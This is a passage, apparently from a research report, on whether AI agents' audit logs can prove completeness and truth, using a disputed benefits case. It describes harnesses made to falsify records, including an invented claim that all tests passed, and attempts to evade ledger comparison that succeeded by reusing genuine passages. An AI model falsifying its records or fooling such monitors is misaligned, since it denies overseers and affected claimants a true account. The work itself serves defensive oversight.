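If the office did anchor r8 and r9, the lawyer has several ways to find them. The most obvious is to request every log entry under the office's identity, but the log's keeper may leave some out, and the log's index may be incomplete. Figuera notes that Rekor does not index the field Sello uses to look up receipts, so a search could return nothing even if the log contains the receipts.

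One remedy is for the keeper to sign a statement that the entries in its answer are all the matches in the first N entries of the log. The lawyer can't verify this from the answer alone. But if somebody later produces an inclusion proof for another match among those N entries, it will show that the keeper signed a false statement. Figuera sees a move in this direction in SCRAPI, the SCITT group's specification for communicating with a log. According to the IETF, SCRAPI was awaiting publication as an RFC in late November.

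A log's operator could also prove that a case has no entry by keeping a second Merkle tree sorted by case number. If cases 4,116 and 4,118 are neighbours in that tree, it has no entry for case 4,117. Somebody would still have to check that the tree was sorted and included every entry in the main log.

A full scan avoids the problem, because the lawyer's own program reads every entry without relying on anyone else's index. If the office anchored each record separately, the scan would find ten entries under its identity at about the time of the run, and the lawyer could ask what the last two were. If the office anchored its records in hourly batches, the scan would find only a single hash, and the lawyer couldn't tell from it how many records the rent case produced.

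If every entry is copied to several logs, one dishonest keeper can't hide an entry from a lawyer who searches them all. The office has to publish the list of logs in advance. Under Sello, the token that authorises an agent can contain such a list, and each receipt names the log that holds it. Dividing the records among several logs without copying them makes records easier to miss, because the lawyer may forget to search one of the logs. The same risk arises when Sigstore replaces a Rekor log during a long appeal.

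An auditor may also want to know whether the office can still produce the records behind its hashes. *Digest-Only Evidence Logs*, an eight-page draft dated 8 October on the IETF's list, covers completeness, disclosure and sampling for logs that hold only hashes, using the same kind of tree as Certificate Transparency. In general, an auditor samples such a log by picking entries at random after the operator has anchored them, then asking for the matching records. If a fraction q of the records is missing, the chance that m random picks hit at least one of them is about

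1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

Suppose the agency has anchored 12,500 runs in a day and can't produce 125 of them, or 1 per cent. A sample of 300 runs will include at least one of the missing runs with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the agency has withheld only the rent case, the same sample has a 2.4 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can therefore reveal that many records are missing, but it is unlikely to find a particular claimant's missing record, so the claimant's lawyer should ask for that record directly.

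### Why the office's log cannot prove its own completeness

None of these searches can find a record that never existed. Zhao proves that this limit does not depend on the quality of the log. In Zhao's model, the operator may omit actions from its records but never invents any, while independent parties accurately record what passes through them. An auditor's rule is sound if it calls a claim supported only when the claim is true, and contradicted only when it is false.

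The office's records cannot settle the claim that the harness recorded every query to the income register. The agent may have made only the one query they show, or it may have made a second that the harness left out. The records would be identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a second query, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there was not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

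Adding signatures, hash chains or checkpoints does not change the verdict, because the office computes them from the records it chose to submit. The eight records have the root R8 in both worlds, and the same signatures and timestamps are valid in both. Zhao's assumption that the operator never invents records makes the result stronger, because an operator that could also invent them would be harder to audit.

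The proof applies only if the omission changes nothing the auditor reads. The register's own list of queries would differ between the two worlds, so comparing the office's records with that list could show whether a record was omitted. Dogru's *Disclosure Evidence* gives a corresponding warning about a gateway that issues a receipt for each access to a data source. A program that reaches the source by another route leaves no receipt, and no property of the receipt chain reveals that access.

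Disproving completeness is much easier than proving it, because one authentic query missing from the office's records is enough. A missing log is not enough. In Zhao's example of the agent that needs permission to send emails, no permission can be found for one email, but the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. Zhao classes the email as undecidable, because the permission may have been in the lost log, and reports the loss separately as a failure of record-keeping. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail* (2026) states the general rule that a missing record is not a record of absence. Neither the claimant nor the office can therefore use a gap in the office's logs to prove whether there was a second query.

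### Listing the records that should exist

A common reply is that an auditor can use evidence from outside the log to work out what belongs in it. Suppose the office announces in advance that it will record a reply from the register, a finding and an official's approval for every stopped payment. When the rent does not arrive, the claimant knows that the payment has stopped. The lawyer can then demand all three records, and if r6 is missing, the office has broken its own rule even though its hash chain is intact. This doesn't refute Zhao's proof, because the announced rule and the stopped payment are both evidence from outside the log.

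Expected events can also follow a schedule. If the harness has to anchor a "heartbeat" entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, the lawyer expects sixty an hour. A crash at 10:05:30 that erased r8 and r9 would also remove the heartbeat due at 10:06, which shows the lawyer where to look. But if the harness was running normally and did not record repeat queries, all sixty heartbeats would be present. A related problem is that an owner who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or was acting somewhere that issues no receipts. Figuera suggests mandatory heartbeats from designated services for this, but Sello does not yet specify how they would work.

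Refusals are another kind of event worth recording. If a log contains only completed actions, a request without an entry may have been one that the agent refused, or one whose record disappeared. An operator that records every outcome can check whether

requests = completed + refused + failed.

If there are fewer recorded outcomes than requests, an outcome is missing. Sello's receipts have a field for the outcome, with the values "success", "error" and "denied", and the IETF's list includes a draft on refusals, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*. The number of requests should come from outside the harness, for example from the numbered confirmations that applicants receive. Otherwise, if the harness loses both a request and its outcome, the two counts will still match.

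All these lists work best when the steps are fixed, but agents choose many of their own steps. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that different ways of dividing up a task call for different evidence, so an agent's records can't all be checked against a single form. The office can require an approval before every stopped payment, but it can't list in advance every optional step, such as the second query, that an agent might take. A fixed list is therefore good for checking that required records exist, but poor for detecting that a record that would have undermined the decision is missing.

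If an operator can't list some events, it can at least state what its records are meant to cover. The Internet-Draft *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a signed "completeness attestation" for an organisation's inventory of AI systems. It must give the scope of the inventory, the method used to find systems within that scope, the period covered, any known gaps, the number of systems registered and the role of the person responsible. The organisation should issue one at least every quarter, and must issue one whenever the scope changes. Reilly acknowledges that this does not detect an omission. The attestation is useful because an omission then contradicts a statement the organisation signed before anyone complained.

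Reilly's inventory lists systems, not their individual actions, so it would show that the office runs a benefits agent but not how often the agent queried the register. The office could also declare what its audit records cover, and anchor that declaration. If it had declared in January that the harness records every query, evidence of a second query would show that the declaration was false. If it had listed repeat queries as a known gap, the lawyer would have known to ask the register for records of them.

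## Whether an unaltered record is true

Besides the missing query, the claimant disputes two records that the office handed over. Record r3 lists the claimant's income as 1,900 euros, and r6 lists the decision as approved by an official. Both lead to the root R8 that the office anchored on 3 March, so nobody has changed them since. The claimant's lawyer still has to find out whether they were correct when the harness wrote them.

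### Authentic records and reliable records

Archivists treat whether a record is unaltered and whether it is true as separate questions. Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record authentic if it is the document it is presented as, and nobody has manipulated or replaced it since its creation. A record is reliable if it can stand for the fact it describes, as a reliable certificate of citizenship stands for the fact that its holder is a citizen. Reliability depends on how the record is made. It should have every element its form requires, above all a date and the signature of the person responsible for its content, and strict rules should govern who writes it and when.

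Proving that a record is authentic therefore does not make it any more reliable. Duranti (1995) gives the example of an electronic message composed without any set form or procedure. Sealing or time-stamping the message makes it authentic, but nobody can yet treat it as fact. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, cites a definition that makes reliability the sole responsibility of whoever makes the record. In *Trusting records*, Lemieux (2016) applied the distinction to a proposed blockchain land registry and found that the technology could help protect information from alteration but could not guarantee that it was reliable in the first place.

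In the rent case, r3 is authentic if it has not changed since the harness wrote it on 3 March. It is reliable only if the harness copied the register's reply correctly. If a fault made the harness add a back payment to the monthly figure, r3 can be authentic and still give the wrong figure.

The approval in r6 is weaker still. It has a date, but a timer marked the case as approved after a day, and the only signature is the harness's signature on the whole run, so no official has taken responsibility for the approval. Duranti says users need to know that a record's author was competent to make it and had a duty or a direct interest in getting it right, which can't be shown for a timer.

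### The missing premise

The office might defend r3 with an argument like this:

1. The log registered R8 on 3 March.
2. The r3 that the office disclosed leads to R8.
3. So r3 has not changed since 3 March.
4. The harness recorded the register's reply correctly.
5. So the register replied that the claimant earned 1,900 euros.

The first three steps hold if the lawyer's checks pass. The conclusion also needs step 4, which is easy to overlook because the mathematics behind the earlier steps is so strong. The anchor is not evidence for step 4, because the harness wrote r3 before computing the hash. A false r3 would have produced an equally valid root and log receipt.

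Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed statements that link a coding agent's sessions to the code they produced. They write that a valid signature does not show that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. In their design, the reader has to trust the program that captures the sessions, so they keep its log store and signing key out of the agent's reach. That prevents the agent from rewriting its own transcript, but does little to protect a claimant from an operator that runs the capturing program.

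Dai and colleagues tested step 4 directly. They took aider, a harness for programming tasks, added a hash chain to its record, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, saying that all the tests now passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. An anchor for these chains would have verified too, because the records were false from the start.

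None of the sixteen frameworks audited kept a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log of their own, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model did the audit by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code, which may do better or worse.

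### What a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues also tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false entry if the harness's record is all that survives. They gave five harnesses fourteen programming faults to find and repair, with at most seven minutes per run. Eight recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Three AI models then read the records of 140 runs. With each record they got two files that the benchmark itself had written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the changes the agent had made to the code by the end.

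The readers could usually tell from the records what had been wrong with the code. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. When they had only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17 per cent. Five people each read one record per task, and a majority of them named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks. The models' scores may be somewhat too high, because other models graded them. When people regraded 25 answers that were based on the records, they accepted 12, while the grading models had accepted 18.

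They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and say whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. A mechanical rule then traced who had written each passage:

| Reader | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence the rule found corroborated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 |
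| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |

Even the rule was lenient, because it counted a tool's output as corroboration although the harness had filed that output. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, and all of those came from the benchmark's two files. Between 4 and 15 per cent of the quotations did not appear in the material at all. The researchers predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overstate its corroboration by at least 10 points on runs driven by a different company's model, and it did so by 30 points.

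The test closest to the claimant's problem used 115 records and an altered copy of each. The researchers had removed an entry, changed one or added one that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, comparing the two versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. DeepSeek V4 Pro still did slightly better than chance, at 61 per cent. Readers then saw one version at a time:

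| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85 per cent of the altered records, but it also flagged many clean ones. If one record in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of its warnings would be right, compared with about half of Claude Sonnet 5's. The panel of twenty volunteers did worst on changed entries, such as an income that goes from 1,400 to 1,900, and caught 7 of 28. The researchers knew the volunteers, and trained auditors might do better.

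Dai and colleagues also showed two of the models aider's false records, mixed with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted all 14 records with the invented sentence, perhaps because they contained no output from the tests it mentioned. It doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. However, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in the run, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

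A well-made false r3 may not contradict anything, so a stronger model could miss it too, even if it notices more inconsistencies in general. Every other record in the rent case fits an income of 1,900 euros, and a reader of those eight records has nothing else to compare them with.

### Keeping a second account

Dai and colleagues call a record hearsay, after the courtroom rule, if only its own writer vouches for it. Their remedy is to have a party outside the harness keep its own account of the same run. They placed this second writer at two points the harness cannot avoid, since it must send the model a request to get any text and act on its surroundings to get anything done.

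A proxy between the harness and the model records every request and reply. Another program records each process the harness starts and each file it changes. Both write to a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot edit, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest entry. A third program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so later edits to that record also show up.

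A program then splits the harness's record into units, each a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool, and compares them with the ledger. Units found only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and units found only in the record were either invented or altered. Each record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

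If the benefits office had used such a ledger, the proxy would have recorded the register's reply when the harness passed it to the model on 3 March. If the reply gave 1,400 but r3 contains 1,900, r3 would have no match in the ledger and the program would report it, whether the harness wrote the wrong figure in March or a member of staff changed it in May. The proxy would also have recorded any request from the model for a second query to the register. If the records omitted that request, the ledger would show that they were incomplete, even though their numbering runs from r0 to r7 without a gap.

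The comparison has to be mechanical. When Dai and colleagues simply gave their AI readers the ledger along with the record, the readers identified the fault no more often than they had with the record alone.

### How well the comparison works

The researchers ran the comparison on increasingly realistic sets of records. A clean record counts as wrongly flagged if the program reports an invented or changed unit in it:

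| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records with their originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Unseen records, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Rules fixed before the runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
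| The same rules, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The unseen records came from runs driven by a model from another company, DeepSeek. The program found all 28 changed entries, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 inventions. But the figure of one false alarm in 115 is too favorable, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading these records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 clean records. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause. A harness often ends a run without sending the last tool's output back to the model, so the proxy never records that output. The researchers had foreseen this for one record format and extended the exemption to two more after seeing the alarms.

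They therefore ran 84 new runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and committed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no clean record. To check that the rules weren't too loose, they compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of unrelated runs, and the program flagged every one.

With the two harnesses added later, the fixed rules produced no false alarms on 140 clean records. That is good evidence, but an agency with 12,500 runs a day would need more. Even if the 140 runs were independent, zero alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, or some 265 false alarms a day. The runs were not fully independent, because the same fourteen tasks recur throughout.

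The program also found faults that nobody had planted. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and most were misleading because of the dropped replies described earlier. When running GPT-5.5, SWE-agent left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of its saved records. An operator might therefore want a second writer even if it never expects a dispute.

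### Attempts to fool the ledger

A dishonest harness could be designed to evade the rules. To test this, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add one undetectable invention to each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded. The other 35 reused a genuine passage from the same run, and all passed, because the program checked only whether a unit appeared in the ledger. In the rent case, if the agent had also looked up the claimant's partner and the register had returned 1,900 for that person, the harness could have copied that genuine reply into the wrong place.

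After the first round, the researchers changed one line so that each passage in the ledger could corroborate only one passage in the record. In the second round, the attacker knew about the change, and all 50 attempts failed. But the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from the cline harness, while the original rule had flagged none of them.

A more serious problem arises if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the record. The proxy then records that information accurately, and the two accounts agree. The researchers built a harness that changed a failing test result to a passing one before either the model or the record received it, which happened in 11 of 14 runs. The proxy's entries contained the false result, but the environment side had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure.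 Checking these codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

In two of these runs, the agent had not repaired the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 classified both repairs as failed when it had only the harness's record, but as successful when it also had the ledger. A second account can therefore mislead a reader who trusts every part of it equally.

In the rent case, an exit code would not be enough. If the harness added the back payment before passing the figure to the model, the proxy recorded 1,900 and the query still ended successfully. Someone would have to record the register's reply before the harness could change it, or the register would have to sign what it sent, which is the idea behind service receipts. Hardware attestation could show which version of the harness was running, but that version might contain the fault.

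### An honest operator

All these results assume that the operator is honest and only the harness may be at fault. In the study, the operator runs the proxy, the database and the program that compares the two accounts. The harness cannot bypass them, because in the tests with fixed rules the researchers cut off every other route to the network, and none of the 84 runs made an outside connection. But the database's owner can remove its protections and rewrite the ledger. If the benefits office owns the ledger, a claimant who distrusts the office gets only a second document from the same source.

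The company that supplies the model keeps a copy of the model calls that the office cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. They retrieved them within 24 hours, so the test does not show that a lawyer could still get the copies eleven weeks after a decision. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only about three-quarters of the calls. The provider's copies also cover only what the harness sent the model, so if the harness sent a false figure, the copies would repeat it.

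Anchoring helps here because an office can anchor its ledger as well as its records. If it had anchored both by the end of the run, it could not have altered them in May to make them agree. It could still have prepared two matching false accounts in March, but it would have had to falsify the model's side of the conversation as well as its own.

The study covers five harnesses, fourteen short programming tasks and one operator. Programming suits the method unusually well, since a test either passes or fails and its exit code shows which. The researchers didn't test several parts of the rent case. If the run ends when the payment system confirms the stop in r7, that confirmation never goes back to the model, and the ledger can't check its wording. The study also provides little evidence about r6. Three of the harnesses are end-user products, and the researchers answered all their confirmation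 requests in advance, so those runs contain no real human approvals.

Storage and delay are unlikely to be the obstacle. The ledger must hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it stored repeated copies. The proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond to each call.

### Naming the second writer in advance

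Zhao starts instead with the claim an operator makes about approvals. "An official approves every stopped payment" is too vague to audit. An auditable claim must state which policy applies, which actions and period it covers, which records will settle it, who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. These terms must be fixed before anyone opens the records, so that neither side can choose a convenient test afterwards.

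The office might claim that officials approved every payment its agent stopped in March under version 3 of its approval rule. An auditor could settle this with three records: the agent's audit records, the payment system's list of stopped payments, and the login server's list of approvals. If the server's list is complete, one stopped payment without an approval would prove the claim false. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every stopped payment to an approval.

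Each approval must also identify what the official approved, so it should name the claimant, the action and the income figure behind the action. If the server's list records only "approved", the harness could have shown the official a different case or changed the details afterwards. Zhao points out that even this fuller record would not show whether the official understood the decision or just clicked through it.

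If a missing record makes the verdict "undecidable", as with the lost permission log, the auditor must also name the record that would have settled the matter. Someone still has to decide whether the rent gets paid in the meantime. Zhao leaves open for discussion who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information.

A second writer can also leave a question open. In Zhao's example of an agent that sends emails, the mail gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, its entry may have been lost from the log, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which happened unless the gateway records which program sent each email. The income register has the same problem if officials and the agent query it under one login, because a second query on its list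 could have come from an official.

Zhao recommends that standards bodies ask every deployment to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two accounts. The second writer should keep only the fields needed for the decision rule, with limits on access and retention. Zhao has not tested the method, but the advice follows from the proof that an operator's records alone cannot establish that they are complete.

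Who writes the independent records matters more for a claimant than Zhao's example suggests. In that example, they come from other teams in the same firm, which is reasonable when management is auditing the team that runs the agent. But the claimant is in dispute with the whole office, including whoever runs its login server. The income register is a better second writer for r2 and r3 because another public body runs it.

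### A true record of a wrong figure

Even the register's account may not reveal an error. In the last of the five histories, the register sent another person's earnings, and r3 accurately records the figure it sent. The same figure appears in the proxy's ledger, the provider's copies and the register's own list of replies. Comparing the records in either direction reveals no discrepancy, because every party accurately recorded what it sent or received.

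Lemieux (2017), in *Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers as Trusted Recordkeeping Systems*, describes the same problem with land registries that put only hashes of their records on a blockchain. The hash of a mistaken or unauthorised entry in the registry's ordinary database goes onto the blockchain like any other. Lemieux therefore lists accuracy separately from reliability and authenticity.

Record r3 accurately reports the register's reply, but the reply was wrong about what the claimant earned, which the agent needed to know to apply the rule. To show the mistake, the claimant needs evidence from outside the run, such as a payslip, a bank statement or a letter from the employer.

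## Records kept by parties other than the agent's operator

If the income register had signed a statement of the query it received on 3 March and the reply it sent, the claimant's lawyer could compare that statement, called a service receipt, with r2 and r3 without relying on the office. Hardware attestation and recording beneath the agent instead leave the record on the operator's machines and are meant to make it harder for the operator to falsify.

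### How a service writes a receipt

Figuera's protocol, Sello, distinguishes an agent's owner, the person or organisation the agent works for, from its operator, which may be another company. The agent shows an authorisation token to every service it calls. This token is a short signed file that contains the owner's public encryption key.

Had the income register used Sello on 3 March, it would have handled the agent's query as follows:

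1. Check the issuer's signature on the token and take the owner's encryption key from it.
2. Answer the query, or refuse it.
3. Write a receipt that gives the agent's identifier, the type of action, a hash of the query, a hash of the reply, the outcome and the time.
4. Encrypt the receipt with the owner's key.
5. Sign the encrypted receipt with the register's own key.
6. Send it to a log, which returns an inclusion proof.

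The encryption key is in the token because a service usually can't look up who owns the agent calling it. If the agent supplied the key separately, a hijacked agent could substitute another one, and the owner couldn't read the receipts. Changing the key inside the token breaks the issuer's signature.

The owner collects the receipts by hashing the token and searching the logs for that hash, which appears unencrypted in each receipt. A log may not return every match. The owner confirms that each receipt names the log that returned it, and checks its inclusion proof against a witnessed checkpoint. The owner then looks up the service's public key in a signed list, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

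A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the length of the query and reply, because it contains only their hashes. The contents take up 234 bytes, encryption adds 48, the unencrypted header 112, the signature 64 and the packaging 9. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Figuera measured these times with a mock log running in the same program, so they exclude the network and the delay of a real log. A service can answer the agent at once and submit the receipt to the log afterwards, but a crash in between could lose the receipt.

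### What the register's receipt would settle

Suppose the register sent 1,400 euros and the office discloses an r3 that gives 1,900. The lawyer hashes the disclosed reply and finds that the result doesn't match the hash in the receipt. The check works no matter when the wrong figure entered r3. The receipt doesn't contain the true figure, but the lawyer can put 1,400 into the same reply and hash that. If the new hash matches the one in the receipt, the register sent 1,400. The agent applied the income rule in r4 without calling any service, but the match would expose the mistake there too, because 1,400 is below the limit of 1,600.

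The second query would have its own receipt. If the office used a new token for each run, two receipts from the register under one token would indicate two queries. The lawyer could see this without decrypting anything, because the header identifies the signing key and the token.

Reading the receipts is harder, because the benefits office is both the owner and the operator. It holds the decryption key, and if it loses the key, nobody can open the receipts. The lawyer also needs a key to check any decrypted copy the office provides, because the register's signature covers the encrypted contents. Handing over the office's private key would expose every other claimant's receipts, so the office would need software that releases only the key for a single receipt.

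Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as the owner, so the regulator could read it without the owner's cooperation. Nobody has built this for Sello. In the rent case, it would be simpler for the register to give the claimant a signed copy of its reply.

Sello protects against a dishonest operator only if the service is honest. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action. That works poorly here because the office runs both the payment system and the login server. Their receipts would add little to the office's own account, so the evidence for r3 would come from the register alone.

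A dishonest service can also replay an old event by encrypting and signing it again. To catch copies, Sello treats receipts as one event if their signing key, token, action type and hashes are the same and their times match to the second. A register that changed the time would avoid this check and could make it look as if the agent had sent a second query.

An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, and in 2026 no services participate. Figuera admits they have no reason to. Issuing receipts takes computing time, services have to look after a signing key, and a receipt may later be evidence of the service's own mistake. Figuera thinks this could change through regulation, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, or customers willing to pay more for services that issue them. Receipts may be easier to get from a public register than from a commercial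 service, since the benefits office could make them a condition of letting its agent use the register.

Several existing products also issue "receipts", but most sign them on the operator's side. In Agent Receipts the agent platform signs them, and in AgentROA a gateway in the operator's network does. Signet comes closer to signing by the receiving service, because since version 0.4 a tool's server can sign its responses with its own key. Figuera describes this feature, but the paper's comparison table lists Signet as lacking signing by the receiving service. Whenever the office produces a receipt, the lawyer should therefore ask who holds the signing key.

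### What hardware attestation shows

A signature on r3 doesn't confirm that the office ran an approved version of its harness on 3 March. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out, the signature shows that software holding the key signed the record, but not what that software was. Attestation uses the processor to identify the software.

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected region whose contents the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the processor computes a measurement of the program, typically a chain of hashes over the code and data it loads. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key certified by the manufacturer. A verifier checks the signature and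 compares the measurement with the one published for the approved program. The verifier has to trust some part of the hardware from the start, which the IETF's *RFC 9334 RATS Arch & Terms* (2023) calls a root of trust.

A program can tie such a report to a particular record by putting a hash of the record in it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) does this for safety filters. An open-source wrapper runs a developer's private agent in the protected region and passes everything through a published filter. For each input x and response r, the report contains the wrapper's measurement and

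d = Hash(x, r).

The user doesn't need to see the agent's code to confirm that the response came through the filter. The office's harness could use the same method to put R8 in a report.

The measurement is useful only if the lawyer knows which program it belongs to. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a company with private code can prove that some program ran correctly, but this alone won't convince anyone that the program is trustworthy. The survey proposes that an auditor inspect the code and tie the findings to the code's hash. Anyone can then check that the hash in the report matches that of the audited code, while the code stays private.

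### A faulty program with the right measurement

If the harness and its signing key were in the protected region, nobody at the office could use that key to sign an altered r3 directly. Staff could still run the approved harness again in May and give it a false reply from the register, and it would sign the result. The anchor from March would expose this, so anchoring is still needed alongside attestation.

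If the approved harness counts back payments as part of monthly income, it will write 1,900 and the measurement will still be correct. It can also record a wrong figure because it received one. The encrypted connection from the register has to end inside the protected region, or other software on the office's machine could change the reply before the harness reads it.

Attestation is still useful for a fault like this, because an expert can read the code behind the measurement. The expert might find the line that adds the back payment, or see that the harness doesn't record repeat queries. The expert can check r6 in the same way. If the code marks a case as approved after a day without an answer, r6 is no evidence that an official approved it. The code may instead show that this can't happen, which would help the office.

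The measurement usually describes the program as it was when it started. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as foundational but says continuous attestation of running software remains largely undefined. If someone takes over the harness after launch, for instance through hidden instructions in an uploaded document, the measurement may not change.

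The lawyer also has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. Siddique, chief platform officer of the security company OPAQUE, acknowledges in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) that attestation assumes an attacker without physical access. An attack called TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestation reports from fully patched Intel and AMD systems, using a device that costs less than $1,000. With such a key, the office could produce a report for software it had never run. An office with a server in its own building has the access this attack requires. If it rents the server from a cloud company, it would probably need that company's help, so attestation is stronger evidence for the claimant when the office doesn't own the hardware.

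### TRACE

TRACE is a proposed common format for this kind of evidence. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE had contributed the specification, which would move to neutral governance.

The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) lists the type of protected hardware, the software's measurement, the model, a hash of the policy the agent ran under, the number of tool calls and a hash of those calls. It also links to an entry in a public log. The number of calls could help reveal the missing query. The office's eight records show three tool calls, which read the application, queried the register and stopped the payment. If a TRACE record for the same run gave a count of four, it would show that a call was missing from the office's records.

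AgenTrust, the project behind the specification, describes every field as independently verifiable, but this is doubtful for some agents. The sample includes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An operator that uses a model over the internet can't hash the weights on the supplier's computers, so it would have to trust what the supplier reports.

The reference implementation, AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), is a gateway between an agent and its tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. The gateway checks each call against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. By default, it signs one record at the end of each session. The lawyer should check how the office configured it:

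| Setting | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Software mode | Signs records without any proof from the hardware |
| Enforcing | Blocks calls that break the rules |
| Advisory | Logs calls that break the rules but lets them through |
| Silent | Evaluates the rules but neither blocks nor logs anything |

The gateway runs in the protected region, but the income register's server is outside it. The harness can be outside too, in which case the TRACE record doesn't attest to r3. For each call, the record lists the tool, the class of data and the policy decision. These entries could show that the agent queried the register, but they would be the same whether the reply was 1,400 or 1,900. The count of calls is also reliable only if the harness can't reach the register by another route. AgenTrust's sandbox for blocking other routes is experimental.

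OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, made the much broader claim that if people generally adopt TRACE, they can prove what agents "actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Siddique is more careful, saying that today's records cover which tools an agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy was loaded. Coverage of the tool server itself is planned for later. Work to anchor each record in a transparency log was still under way in July.

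The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. This shows interest, but it is a poor measure of how many operators use TRACE, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The software was still a developer preview.

### Recording beneath the agent

A recorder can also run on the same machine as the agent but outside the agent's control, like PunkGo, Zhang's recorder for personal computers. Zhang calls it a kernel, but it is an ordinary program rather than the core of an operating system. An agent submits an action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent may act on the target and has enough budget left. If so, PunkGo adds the action to its Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

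On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record a read-only action and about 1.3 milliseconds to record other actions. It handled roughly 400 actions a second. Producing an inclusion proof took 19 milliseconds for a log of 10,000 entries, and the time grew in proportion to the log's size. Zhang attempted a test with 100,000 entries but found it impractical, so an agency that writes 100,000 records a day would need a better implementation.

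In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five events directly in the database. The event's inclusion proof then failed against the original root. In another, agents submitted fifteen permitted actions and five forbidden ones. PunkGo recorded the fifteen and rejected the five without logging them. Zhang counts this record as complete because PunkGo guarantees a record only of actions that are permitted and within budget. An investigator might care more about the five rejected attempts, and Zhang says PunkGo could be extended to log them.

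PunkGo relies on the agent for the contents of a record. For example, an agent runs a program itself and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that they match what happened. It would therefore accept an r3 with the wrong income and miss a second query that the agent never submitted.

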